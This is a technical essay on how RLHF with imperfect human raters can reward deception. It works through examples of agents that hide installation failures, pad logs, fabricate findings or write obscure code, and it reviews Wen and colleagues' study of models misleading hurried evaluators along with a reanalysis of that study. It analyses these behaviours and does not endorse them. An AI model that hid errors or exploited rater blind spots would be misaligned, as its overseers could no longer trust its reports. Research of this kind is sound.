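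So an auditor can't identify a deceptive policy just by finding that it hides information, since the truly best policy may hide information too. The definition of deceptive inflation allows for this by comparing a policy with the best one. But RLHF lacks one incentive for openness that the assistance game provides. In another example, the user must decide whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. With even odds and no log, the user should decline and gets 0. With a log, the user runs the experiment only when it will work and gets 0.5 on average, so the assistant turns logging on. A rater in RLHF only chooses between episodes and doesn't act on the log afterward, so the agent gains only from how the log looks.

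### Raters who learn how the AI behaves

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a user who knows the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs however much the assistant hides. Interference leaves such a user less certain without biasing their beliefs. Proposition D.1 of Lang and colleagues is the corresponding result for raters. It shows that J_obs equals J if the rater knows the policy, knows how the environment works, and reasons perfectly, even when observation is random. The proof averages the rater's expectations over all the logs that the policy produces, which gives the policy's true average return.

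If an agent attempts CUDA silently every time, with p = 0.5 and r = 1, an informed rater knows that a silent log always means a hidden failure and values it at −5. The apparent return is then 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, which equals the true return.

The rater's values have to match the true values only on average. Suppose that in half of its episodes the agent stops after installing the drivers, and in the rest it goes on to attempt the CUDA installation silently. One in three silent logs then hides a failure, so the informed rater values every silent log at −1. That is 4 too high for a hidden failure and 2 too low for an honest stop, but honest stops are twice as common as hidden failures, so the errors cancel.

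Deceptive inflation thus depends on beliefs that lag behind the policy. A rater who gradually learns what silent logs mean grows more suspicious, and the table shows what training favors at each level of suspicion when r = 1. The numbers are average apparent returns, except in the last row.

| Suspicion | p = 0.5: silent / open | Favored | p = 0.1: stop / silent / open | Favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
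| 0 | 6 / 3.5 | Silent | 1 / 2 / −2.5 | Silent |
| 0.5 | 4.5 / 3.5 | Silent | −2 / −0.7 / −2.5 | Silent |
| 0.8 | 3.6 / 3.5 | Silent | −3.8 / −2.3 / −2.5 | Silent |
| 0.9 | 3.3 / 3.5 | Open | −4.4 / −2.9 / −2.5 | Open |
| 1 | 3 / 3.5 | Open | −5 / −3.4 / −2.5 | Open |
| True return | 3 / 3.5 | Open is best | 1 / −3.4 / −2.5 | Stopping is best |

As before, enough suspicion produces the right behavior when p = 0.5 but not when p = 0.1. When p = 0.1, the silent attempt's lead over stopping is p × (10 + p_H(5 + r)), which grows from 1 to 1.6 as suspicion rises. Suspicion still reduces the damage, because an open attempt falls short of stopping by 3.5, compared with 4.4 for a silent one.

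This does not conflict with Proposition D.1, which implies that each policy looks exactly as good as it is when the rater's beliefs match the policy being evaluated. Each row of the table applies one set of beliefs to all the policies.

It is not enough for the rater's beliefs to keep up with the agent's current policy. Suppose that p = 0.1, the agent always stops, and the rater knows this. The rater correctly values a silent log at 1. Under those ratings a silent attempt scores 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2, so training moves the agent to silent attempts, whose true return is −3.4. Once the rater learns of the change, they value a silent log at −5, and training moves the agent to open attempts. From then on the agent produces no silent logs, so the rater gets no new evidence about what they mean. The agent keeps making attempts that will probably fail if the rater stays suspicious, and returns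 to silent attempts if the rater relaxes. Stopping can't last, because a rater who trusts silent logs enough to favor stopping will rate silent attempts even higher. Even with p = 0.5, an open agent's good behavior depends on the rater remembering why silence was suspicious.

Emmons and colleagues show that knowing the initial policy and the exact rule by which it updates is enough for a rater to have calibrated beliefs about a policy that changes between rounds, but a paid annotator knows neither. Developers can make the ratings more current by collecting fresh comparisons after each round of training, but the agent still trains on ratings that reflect its earlier behavior.

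### Telling the learning algorithm what the rater believes

A designer could leave the rater's beliefs unchanged and correct for them in the learning algorithm. An algorithm given the information that the rater took a silent log for an honest stop can attribute the approval to stopping. Lang and colleagues analyze this approach assuming that the algorithm is given the exact values of the belief matrix B and β.

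Their Theorem 5.2 states what unlimited comparisons can then reveal. They determine the true returns up to an additive constant and up to anything in a set called the ambiguity:

ambiguity = ker B ∩ im Γ

The first part, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for each log. The second, im Γ, contains every pattern of returns that can come from adding up rewards for individual states. A change that belongs to both may alter what the AI ought to do, but it doesn't alter any choice probability, so no amount of data can reveal it.

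The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the command suppresses error messages. If the rater considers the two commands equally likely, adding 100 to the return for success with the suppressing command and subtracting 100 from the return for success with the other leaves the apparent return at 11. An algorithm that happened to infer these returns would train the agent to suppress error messages, even though it had a perfect model of the rater.

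The NumPy example has none, even though the rater there also can't tell a quiet success from a decision to stop after Python. Other episodes provide the missing information. The logs show whether Python was installed when NumPy failed, and the difference in return between those two cases is the value of installing Python. The algorithm can use that to work out the value of stopping, and then use the rating of the ambiguous log to work out the value of a quiet success. This works only because returns are sums of rewards for states.

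Lang and colleagues tested the idea in four settings where standard RLHF fails, all with r = 1. They gave the algorithm an artificial rater's exact choice probabilities and beliefs.

| Setting | Standard RLHF learns to | Belief-aware learning learns to | Best policy found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5, suspicion 0.5 | Attempt silently | Attempt silently | No |
| CUDA, p = 0.1, suspicion 0.9 | Attempt openly | Stop after the drivers | Yes |
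| NumPy, p = 0.5, trust 0.9 | Stop after Python | Install with default logging | Yes |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, trust 0.1 | Install with verbose logging | Install with default logging | Yes |

Belief-aware learning fixed three of the four cases, including one with low success that no level of suspicion could fix. But the theory predicts a remaining ambiguity in both CUDA settings, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second to luck. Only the two NumPy results show the method working for the intended reason. In the second setting, the rater also still underestimates the agent, by 5.4 on average. The agent stops anyway because the algorithm discounts the low ratings.

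Where ambiguity remains, belief-aware learning can do worse than standard RLHF. Lang and colleagues describe two equally poor actions that look alike and a better third action that is recognizable. Standard RLHF picks the third. The belief-aware algorithm might assign a huge value to one poor action and a huge loss to the other, since the two average out, and then train the agent to take the overvalued one. A practical version would need some rule for choosing among the returns that fit the feedback, or for acting cautiously when they disagree.

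The method also works when observation is random. In Appendix C.4, the algorithm is given what really happened and how likely each event is to produce each log, but not which log the rater saw. Suppose that outcome a is worth −1 and outcome b is worth 2, and that the log indicates the right outcome two times in three. A Bayesian rater who starts with even odds values a log indicating a at 0 and one indicating b at 1. When comparing the two outcomes, the rater picks b 57.7% of the time, from which standard RLHF infers a difference of only 0.31. The informed algorithm has to undo the averaging over logs before it takes the logarithm. It first calculates that the rater prefers a log indicating b to one indicating a 73% of the time. The logarithm of those odds gives a difference of 1 in apparent return, and correcting for the rater's beliefs gives the true difference of 3.

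This works when the observation is a noisy version of the events, the noise is invertible, and the Bayesian rater gives every course of events a nonzero probability. It isn't enough for each event to produce a different mix of logs. If one event's mix were halfway between those of two others, the comparisons would not determine the returns, even though a long enough run of logs would identify each event.

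Of course, no designer could write down a person's belief matrix exactly. Theorem 5.4 addresses this, provided that there is no ambiguity to begin with. If the assumed matrix differs from the true one by at most ρ, then

error in returns ≤ ρ × size of returns × XY(12XY² + 1)

Sizes here are standard vector and matrix norms. Y is the size of the belief matrix, restricted to returns that state rewards can produce. X is large when very different returns would look almost the same to the rater. The bound also requires ρ to be at most Y and at most √(Y² + 1/(2X)) − Y.

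In the example with outcomes a and b, Y is 1 and X is 9, so ρ can be at most 0.027. If the designer overstates the rater's confidence in the log by half a percentage point, ρ is 0.01, and the theorem allows an error nearly ten times the size of the returns. The actual error is about 3%, since the algorithm infers a difference of 2.91 instead of 3. A sharper bound that Lang and colleagues give for invertible square matrices allows an error of 18%. The theorem therefore guarantees accurate returns if the model of the rater is accurate enough, but its bound is much too loose to be useful for deciding how accurate the model needs to be.

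### Beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modeling raters' beliefs about features, the properties of an output that the rater cares about, because real raters don't hold beliefs about complete courses of events. Each output has each feature to some degree, and the rater places a value on each feature. The true return is the sum of these values, each weighted by the degree to which the feature is present. The rating is the same sum, weighted by the degree to which the rater believes each feature is present. The main analysis assumes numerical ratings, and an appendix covers comparisons.

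A designer who knows what the rater believed about each output can solve linear equations for the values. The equations determine the returns if the rater's beliefs about the outputs they saw vary enough to span every combination of features that can actually occur. Lang and Forré call such a belief model complete.

One of the paper's examples concerns code with four relevant features: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The rater sees four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Since the rater never believes a vulnerability is present, the ratings don't show how bad vulnerabilities are, and an algorithm could infer that they are good. Adding a fifth piece, in which the rater notices a vulnerability, resolves the ambiguity even though the rater still misses the first one.

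Suppose that valid code is worth 1 and a vulnerability subtracts 10. The rater gives −9 to the piece with the noticed vulnerability and 1 to the piece with the missed one. If the algorithm treats the rater as having seen both vulnerabilities, it has two contradictory ratings for code with the same features, and a least-squares fit would estimate the penalty for a vulnerability at 5. Modeling which vulnerability the rater missed gives the correct estimate of 10.

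This still requires knowing the rater's features and beliefs, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. One belief model covers another if, whatever values the rater might hold, it can reproduce both the true returns and the ratings those values would lead to. A designer could then use a covering model without knowing the true one. If the covering model is also complete, any values in it that fit the ratings give the correct returns. However, a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. Adding features makes a model more likely to cover the rater's beliefs, but the rater then has to judge more varied outputs to remove the ambiguity.

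Lang and Forré suggest adapting foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind current AI systems, as a source of features. Research with sparse autoencoders, a tool for analyzing a network's internals, has found linear maps from a language model's internal representations to features that people can interpret. Coverage follows if one such map turns the model's features into the rater's and also turns the model's representation of the rater's beliefs into the rater's actual beliefs.

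The paper is theoretical and leaves that to future experiments. The second condition looks harder to meet, because a network must represent a particular person's mistakes as well as the facts. In the code example, it would have to represent both that the vulnerability exists and that this rater missed it. If it wrongly represented the rater as having seen the vulnerability, the algorithm would treat the approval as evidence that vulnerabilities do little harm.

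## Raters who do not follow the Boltzmann choice rule

Under the Boltzmann formula, a rater chooses the better-looking option more often, and the log-odds of the choice are proportional to the difference in apparent return. The second assumption is much stronger than the first. A real rater can satisfy only the first, or neither, and some of the model's predictions depend on more of the formula than others.

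### Noise that rescales and noise that distorts

The mildest departure is a rater who is noisier than the algorithm assumes, but equally noisy on every pair. This only rescales the learned returns, so with unlimited data the best policy is unchanged unless training includes a KL penalty. Halving the returns while the penalty stays fixed is equivalent to doubling the penalty, so training on noisier ratings moves the AI less far from where it started, whether the changes are good or bad.

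The result in the CUDA example holds under much larger departures from the Boltzmann rule. The trained behavior depends only on the order of three scores (visible success, visible error and silence), because the two commands differ only after a failure and a silent attempt always scores higher than stopping. Any choice rule that ranks the logs by their apparent returns therefore gives the same behavior and the same threshold, 5/(5 + r).

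Noise that varies from item to item is more harmful. Suppose a rater values a draft at 0, a simple answer at 2 and a complicated answer at 4. The rater compares the simple answer with the draft at β = 1, but compares any pair that includes the complicated answer at β = 0.1, because that answer is hard to follow. The simple answer beats the draft 88% of the time, while the complicated answer beats the draft 60% of the time and the simple answer 55%. When all three pairs are equally common in the data, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their total wins. The simple answer's win rates add up to 0.88 + 0.45 = 1.33 and the complicated answer's to 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15, so training favors the simple answer, even though the rater values the complicated one twice as highly and picks it more often when comparing the two directly.

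This kind of noise pulls the scores of hard-to-judge work toward zero, which lowers scores for good work and raises them for bad work. A plainly reported failure worth −4 gets a score of −4 against the draft. If the agent reports the same failure so confusingly that β drops to 0.1, the score rises to −0.4. The rater has no false belief about the failure's value, so the overestimation error is zero, but the agent still gains by reporting the failure unclearly.

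### Lapses and rare disasters

People also make mistakes that don't depend on how close the options are, such as pressing the wrong key. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) allowed for this in their reward model by assuming that the rater answers at random 10% of the time. They reasoned that a person's error rate doesn't fall to zero even when the difference between the options is extreme. They didn't explain why they chose 10%, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) fits the rate to the data instead. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated raters, reverses a fixed share of answers. Reversing 5% is mathematically the same as answering 10% at random.

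With β = 1, such a rater picks A over B with probability

P(A over B) = 0.05 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B))))

However bad B is, the probability that the rater rejects it never exceeds 0.95, so the log-odds never exceed ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. An algorithm that applies the plain Boltzmann formula to a direct comparison therefore cannot learn a difference larger than that.

Suppose an agent can move a company's database carefully, which is worth 0, or quickly, which is worth 2 if the move succeeds and −100 if it destroys the data. The rater sees everything. The quick method is better only if the chance of disaster is below 2%. But when the rater compares each outcome with the careful job, the algorithm learns a value of 1.68 for quick success and −2.94 for the disaster, so training favors the quick method until the chance of disaster reaches 36%.

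Comparing intermediate options can correct much of this. Suppose there are 49 outcomes between the careful job and the disaster, each worth 2 less than the one before, and the rater compares only neighbors. Each step has log-odds of 1.68, far below the ceiling, and the log-odds of the 50 steps add up to 84.

| Comparisons collected | Learned value of the disaster | Training favors the quick method below a disaster risk of |
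|---|---|---|
| (True values) | −100 | 2.0% |
| Direct only | −2.9 | 36% |
| Neighbors only | −84 | 2.0% |
| Neighbors, plus as many direct comparisons as there are for each step | −67 | 2.4% |
| Neighbors, plus ten times that many direct comparisons | −4.0 | 30% |

The chain gives the right threshold because it shrinks the gain and the loss by the same factor, as a lower β would. This requires steps of similar size, because the lapses remove nearly half of the difference over a step of 5 but only a tenth over very small steps. The chain also requires outcomes at every intermediate level of badness, which a dataset of ordinary answers and a few catastrophes won't contain.

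The last two rows show that the repair is fragile. A model that has learned a gap of 84 predicts that raters will never pick the disaster in a direct comparison. Raters pick it 5% of the time, and each of those labels is so improbable under the model that fitting it shrinks the whole chain.

Building the correct lapse rate into the model, as Christiano and colleagues do, removes this distortion but can't restore the missing information. A rater who lapses picks the better option 94.996% of the time when the gap is 10 and 95% of the time when it is 100, so distinguishing the two gaps would take tens of millions of comparisons.

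In the database example, the rater's beliefs are accurate, every estimation error is zero, and the favored policy shows neither deceptive inflation nor overjustification. The guarantee that RLHF finds the best policy therefore depends on the Boltzmann choice rule as well as on raters seeing everything.

### Biases and cycles

Unlike noise and lapses, a systematic bias can make a rater more likely to choose the worse option in a direct comparison. *B-Pref* includes a short-sighted simulated rater that gives more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning. Suppose an agent does damage worth −3 in the first half of an episode and repairs worth 2 in the second, and the rater gives the first half only half weight. The rater values the episode at 0.5, although its true value is −1, and so prefers it to an episode in which the agent does nothing, which is worth 0. More comparisons only reduce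 the uncertainty in the algorithm's estimate of the wrong value. A rater's preference for answers that agree with their own opinions has the same effect.

A rater may also choose in a cycle, for example by attending to accuracy in one pair, brevity in another and tone in a third. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. With equal numbers of each pair, a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for each pair. If the developers never collect comparisons between A and C, the fit scores A 1.7 higher than C and predicts that A will win 84% of the time, when it would win only 30%. The developers could not detect this error from the other two pairs, however much data they collected on them.

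### What a wrong model of the rater costs

Theorists have studied such mistakes mainly in inverse reinforcement learning, which uses demonstrations of a person's behavior to infer the reward that the person is pursuing. The results are relevant to comparisons, but not all of them carry over.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors in the assumed model are harmless. An algorithm that assumes the Boltzmann model can still learn the correct order of all policies if β is wrong, but not if the model is wrong in any other way. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates this result. The algorithm can still find the best policy if the person sometimes takes every action but takes the best ones most often.

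The second result covers lapses in demonstrations, but not in comparisons of finished episodes. When the chance of disaster is 5%, the quick method is worth −3.1 on average, and a demonstrator who acts at random 10% of the time still chooses the careful method 91% of the time, so the algorithm correctly infers that the careful method is better. The demonstrator chooses between methods and so weighs the risk before acting. A rater who compares finished episodes judges each outcome after chance has settled it. The algorithm must then calculate how the risk affects each method's value, which requires accurate differences in value between outcomes. Comparisons therefore depend more on the accuracy of the choice formula than demonstrations do, at least when outcomes are uncertain. Asking raters to compare methods along with their risks would remove this disadvantage, if raters could judge the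 risks.

Researchers disagree about how large an error a slightly wrong human model causes in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a pessimistic result and an optimistic one, both for demonstrations. The pessimistic result applies to continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any dataset and any assumed model, they construct a person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model, but whose squared reward error is more than half the largest possible. This person is biased at exactly the actions that happen to be in the dataset, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

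The optimistic result bounds the error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the person and the model

The divergence is the KL divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and the assumed ones, averaged over the situations they encounter. The bound applies to the squared error, so halving the bound on the error itself requires a model with a quarter of the divergence. The theorem assumes that a single reward fits the data best and that the choice probabilities are strongly log-concave in the reward, with c measuring how strongly. Roughly, the second assumption means that raising an option's reward must never make that option less attractive at one point and more attractive at another.

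Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing game. The players tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play toward the players' real behavior, the error in the inferred landing site fell steadily. This result is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number.

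If we treat a comparison as a one-step task with two actions, we can check the assumption for the raters above. A rater who lapses 10% of the time violates it. Once the gap between two options exceeds about 1.5, the logarithm of the probability of picking the worse one stops being concave, because it levels off at ln 0.05. The reassuring bound therefore doesn't cover comparisons in which one option is a disaster. Even without lapses, c is small when gaps are large. For a Boltzmann rater with β = 1, c is about 0.1 at a gap of 2 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10, so the bound is about 2,300 times looser at the larger gap.

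Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reject Hong and colleagues' measure of error because two rewards can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders. Their own distance depends on how rewards rank policies and ignores the rewards' scale. Under this distance, no continuous model of behavior, including the Boltzmann model, guarantees a small error when the observed behavior differs slightly from what the model predicts.

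In the simplest cases behind this result, the rater is nearly indifferent between two options. A person who values A above B by 0.01 picks A 50.25% of the time, so a bias of half a percentage point toward B reverses the inferred preference. This is the largest possible error under the distance measure, but acting on the reversed preference loses only 0.01 in value. The theorem therefore gives good reason to distrust guarantees about the learned reward, but less reason to expect behavior that loses much value.

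Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small mistake about the person's discount rate, or about how actions change the world, can produce a large error. These mistakes matter because a demonstrator plans ahead and the algorithm has to reconstruct the plan. They matter less for a learner that gives each finished episode its own score, like the one in Lang and colleagues' model.

Comparisons also avoid a mistake described in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), because the algorithm knows which two options the rater had. For example, if a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper bag, a robot that assumes they saw both infers that they like flashy packaging. In simulated demonstrations, some mistakes of this kind canceled out on average, but the worst kind led the robot to infer the opposite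 of the truth.

A person's irrationality can even help an algorithm learn the reward if the type of irrationality is known. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated demonstrators with biases such as optimism, short-sightedness and loss aversion. For most biases, at some setting, an algorithm with a correct model of the bias learned more than it could from a perfectly rational person, because biased behavior varied more with the reward. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four possible rewards and so revealed almost nothing about which one applied, while a driver who planned only three steps ahead revealed about half of the available information.

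The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When the algorithm wrongly assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was often enough to do better than assuming a Boltzmann demonstrator. The researchers chose both the bias and the reward in these simulations, so the results don't show how to identify a real rater's bias.

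In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behavior alone can't identify a person's reward. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into actions. Any reward fits any behavior, given a suitable planner. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this. A person who pursues a reward competently behaves identically to one who pursues its opposite with perfectly reversed judgment, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. Choosing between them requires what the paper calls normative assumptions, which observation can't supply.

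Their theorems concern observed actions, but the reversal works for comparisons too. Changing the sign of both β and every return leaves all the choice probabilities in the Boltzmann formula the same. No set of comparisons can therefore test the assumption that β is positive, meaning that raters tend to pick what they value, though this assumption is very safe. Comparisons also cannot show whether a rater who favors long answers values length or is fooled by it, and here neither answer is safe to assume. To settle that question, a designer needs other evidence, such as what raters choose after someone has pointed out the padding.

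### Is the Boltzmann rater an optimistic assumption?

Lang and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality optimistic, and the main argument for that view is that a Boltzmann-rational person's errors can reveal information about the reward. Chan and colleagues prove a version of this argument, which Emmons also makes, for demonstrations. They show that in some tasks a perfectly rational person reveals nothing about the reward, while a Boltzmann-rational one reveals everything. The database example also supports this view, since a Boltzmann rater who sees everything leads RLHF to the best policy, but a rater with lapses may not.

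A rater who conveys less information doesn't necessarily reward deception more. In the CUDA example with r = 1 and a suspicion of 0.5, a Boltzmann rater values a silent log at −2 and a visible error at −4, so the agent learns to hide failures. A cautious rater might instead judge each log by the worst explanation they consider possible. They would value a silent log at −5, and the agent would learn to show its errors. As with a very suspicious Boltzmann rater, showing errors is the best policy only when the installation succeeds more than a third of the time.

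This works only if the rater is very cautious. If a rater weighs probabilities normally but counts losses double, the suspicion needed for open logging falls only from 0.83 to 0.82.

Lapses can also discourage deception, because the ceiling that made the agent careless about disasters limits what it can gain from an extravagant lie. Suppose an agent can report a modest genuine finding worth 2 or fabricate a breakthrough. The fabrication is worth −20 but looks worth 20 unless the rater catches it, which happens 30% of the time. A Boltzmann rater's comparisons give fabrication an average score of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 8, so training favors it. If the rater has 10% lapses and compares each report directly with an empty one worth 0, a believed breakthrough scores only 2.9 and an exposed one −2.9. Fabrication then averages 1.2 against 1.7 for the genuine finding, so training favors honesty.

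Uniform noise has a similar but weaker effect when there is a KL penalty. With an even chance of success, hiding CUDA failures raises the apparent return by 1 on average. If the agent starts out equally likely to use either command and the penalty has a weight of 1, a rater with β = 1 trains it to hide failures 73% of the time, compared with 52% for a rater with β = 0.1. The noisier rater also does less to encourage good behavior.

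Lang and colleagues are right that practical problems can be at least as bad as those in their model, since real raters can cause failures that Boltzmann raters would not. But a real rater may give an AI more or less reason to deceive than a Boltzmann rater does, depending on how the rater departs from the formula. Lapses favor an agent that risks rare disasters and penalize one that depends on rare large successes, while noise on confusing items rewards an agent for obscuring its failures.

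## Time pressure, fatigue and answers without a settled preference

The raters in the examples so far make mistakes, but they usually read what they are shown and know what they want. Real raters, such as paid annotators working through long queues or users clicking thumbs-up in passing, often do neither. A rater in a hurry may choose less reliably, be less suspicious, or read less of the output. In the formal model, these are changes to β, the belief matrix and the observation function respectively, and they have different effects on what the AI learns.

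### What haste does to the installation example

Suppose CUDA installs half the time, r = 1, and a careful rater's suspicion is 0.9. That suspicion is above the threshold of 0.83, so the rater trains the agent to log openly. The table gives average apparent returns for this rater and three hurried ones.

| Rater | Silent attempt | Open attempt | Training favors | Overestimate of the open attempt |
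|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, suspicion 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.5 | Open | 0 |
| Chooses more noisily | 3.3 | 3.5 | Open | 0 |
| Suspicion falls to 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | Silent | 0 |
| Suspicion falls to 0.5, misses error messages | 4.5 | 4.5 | Neither | 1 |

As before, noise that is equal on every pair doesn't change what the agent learns, but a suspicion below the threshold leads the agent to hide its failures.

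A rater who misses the error message sees only that the drivers installed, and values that log at −2 whether the agent showed the failure or hid it. The agent therefore no longer has an incentive to hide failures. But the rater still overrates visible failures, valuing them at −2 when they are worth −4. Since half the attempts fail, the average overestimate across all attempts is 1.

This kind of haste also encourages reckless attempts. If CUDA installs only 20% of the time, an open attempt is worth −1 and stopping is worth 1. A rater who misses errors sees the attempt as worth 0.6 and stopping as worth −2, so training favors the attempt. Even an agent that records every error in its log then meets both conditions for deceptive inflation, because nobody reads the log.

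The incentive to hide disappears only if the rater misses every error. If the rater misses a share m of them and gives numerical ratings, hiding a failure gains the agent (1 − m) × (5 − p_H(5 + r)) on average. The gain shrinks as m rises, but it changes sign at the same suspicion as before, 5/(5 + r). Using comparisons changes the amounts but not the order of the scores. Under the KL penalty used earlier, a rater with a suspicion of 0.5 who misses nine errors in ten trains the agent to hide failures about 52% of the time, compared with 73% for a rater who reads everything.

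The agent may also influence how much the rater misses. Suppose the rater, again with a suspicion of 0.5, overlooks 20% of errors in a short log and 80% in a long one. The rater then values a failure reported in a short log at −3.6 on average, and the same failure in a long log at −2.4. The agent therefore gains 1.2 per failure by padding the log, without suppressing anything.

### Evaluators with three minutes or ten

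The best-known experiment on whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people used evaluators with limited time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models on two tasks and measured how well people could judge the models' outputs before and after training.

The first task was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. The second was APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. Both tasks have right answers, so the researchers could compare the raters' approval with whether the answers were correct.

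The researchers used three sources of reward. For QuALITY, one reward model imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments from an earlier study, and another learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of two models. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that evaluators mostly ran two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in APPS. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

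After training, 35 evaluators hired through the freelancing site Upwork judged the QuALITY answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students who had experience with Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run tests. Each group judged outputs for 250 questions without knowing which model had produced them, and earned more for correct verdicts. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong.

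| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every setting, but correctness hardly improved. The headline increases in false positives, 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS, are in percentage points, and the QuALITY figure is for the task-specific reward.

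These results fit the definition of deceptive inflation well. When outputs are either right or wrong, J_obs is the approval rate, the average overestimate is the share of outputs that evaluators wrongly accept, and the average underestimate is the share they wrongly reject. The two shares add up to the evaluators' error rate, and the overestimate minus the underestimate equals the approval rate minus the correctness rate. If correctness did not change, the overestimate rose by about 11 points with the task-specific reward, 8 with the Chatbot Arena reward and 14 in programming. Training therefore raised both the apparent return and the overestimate. With the task-specific reward, the underestimate also rose by about 5 points, so evaluators became worse at recognizing correct answers.

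The formal definition uses the best policy, a stronger reference than the original model. Wen and colleagues came closer to that reference by also training models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and their errors misled evaluators much less often. The problem therefore came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The evaluators' methods also match the idea of an observation function. Nobody can read a 5,000-token passage properly in three minutes, so evaluators relied on the model's argument, and the trained model had become better at fabricating or selecting evidence. In programming, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators depended on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's wrong program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem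 passed 58.3% of the full set, though such programs typically failed the evaluator's first test. Evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained model's work, using the full three minutes for both models' answers and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

But the experiment can't show that haste caused the errors, because everyone had the same time limit for a given task. The correct answers to the QuALITY questions came from people without time limits. This suggests that more time would have helped, but it doesn't show how much more time would have reduced the effect of training.

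The time limit applied only to the people who judged the finished models, so it did not affect the training either. The judgments behind the task-specific reward came from people with no time limit, yet false positives rose slightly more with that reward than with the one from Chatbot Arena, whose users may spend as little as a minute on a comparison. The programming reward involved no raters. The experiment is therefore evidence that optimizing a flawed score can produce work that fools people in a hurry, but it is not evidence that raters' hurry caused the flaw.

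### A reward model that never saw the story

A later reanalysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a more basic problem with the QuALITY experiments. In the code, neither reward model received the story that the questions were about. They received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model being trained received only the opening of the story, at most 482 tokens. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll estimate that 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

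The critics first used the Chatbot Arena reward to reproduce the original pattern, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. The trained models had learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time. The critics then switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, gave both the model and the reward model the full story, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but withheld the full story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. Most of the accuracy gain therefore came from the full story, while the original failure also depended on something else they had changed.

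According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. This defense has some merit, since the formal theory is about raters who can't see everything. But cutting the story also removed the model's honest option, because the model usually couldn't have found the answer whatever the reward. The research agent in the earlier example, by contrast, could have done the research but fabricated instead.

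The reanalysis changes the conclusion less than a failed replication usually would, because it didn't repeat the human study. The original trained models did mislead their evaluators, and nobody has shown otherwise. But the reanalysis casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would produce such models, and on how large the effect would be. The critics retrained models in only one of the three settings. In the programming setting, they found that the experiment's code truncated about 30% of problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they didn't test this.

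Even the corrected model could be more persuasive when it is wrong. Suppose people accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, as they did for the original trained model, and 46.7% of the wrong answers from before training. Because wrong answers fell from 51% to 28% of the total, the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted would fall from 24% to 20%. A user who received a wrong answer would be more likely to accept it than before training, but the average overestimate would be lower, so training wouldn't count as deceptive inflation relative to the starting model.

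### Ratings without a preference behind them

Questions about a story have right answers even if an evaluator doesn't find them. Raters also judge tone, tact and harm, and they may have no view on these until someone asks. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and they call such answers non-attitudes. People may also construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

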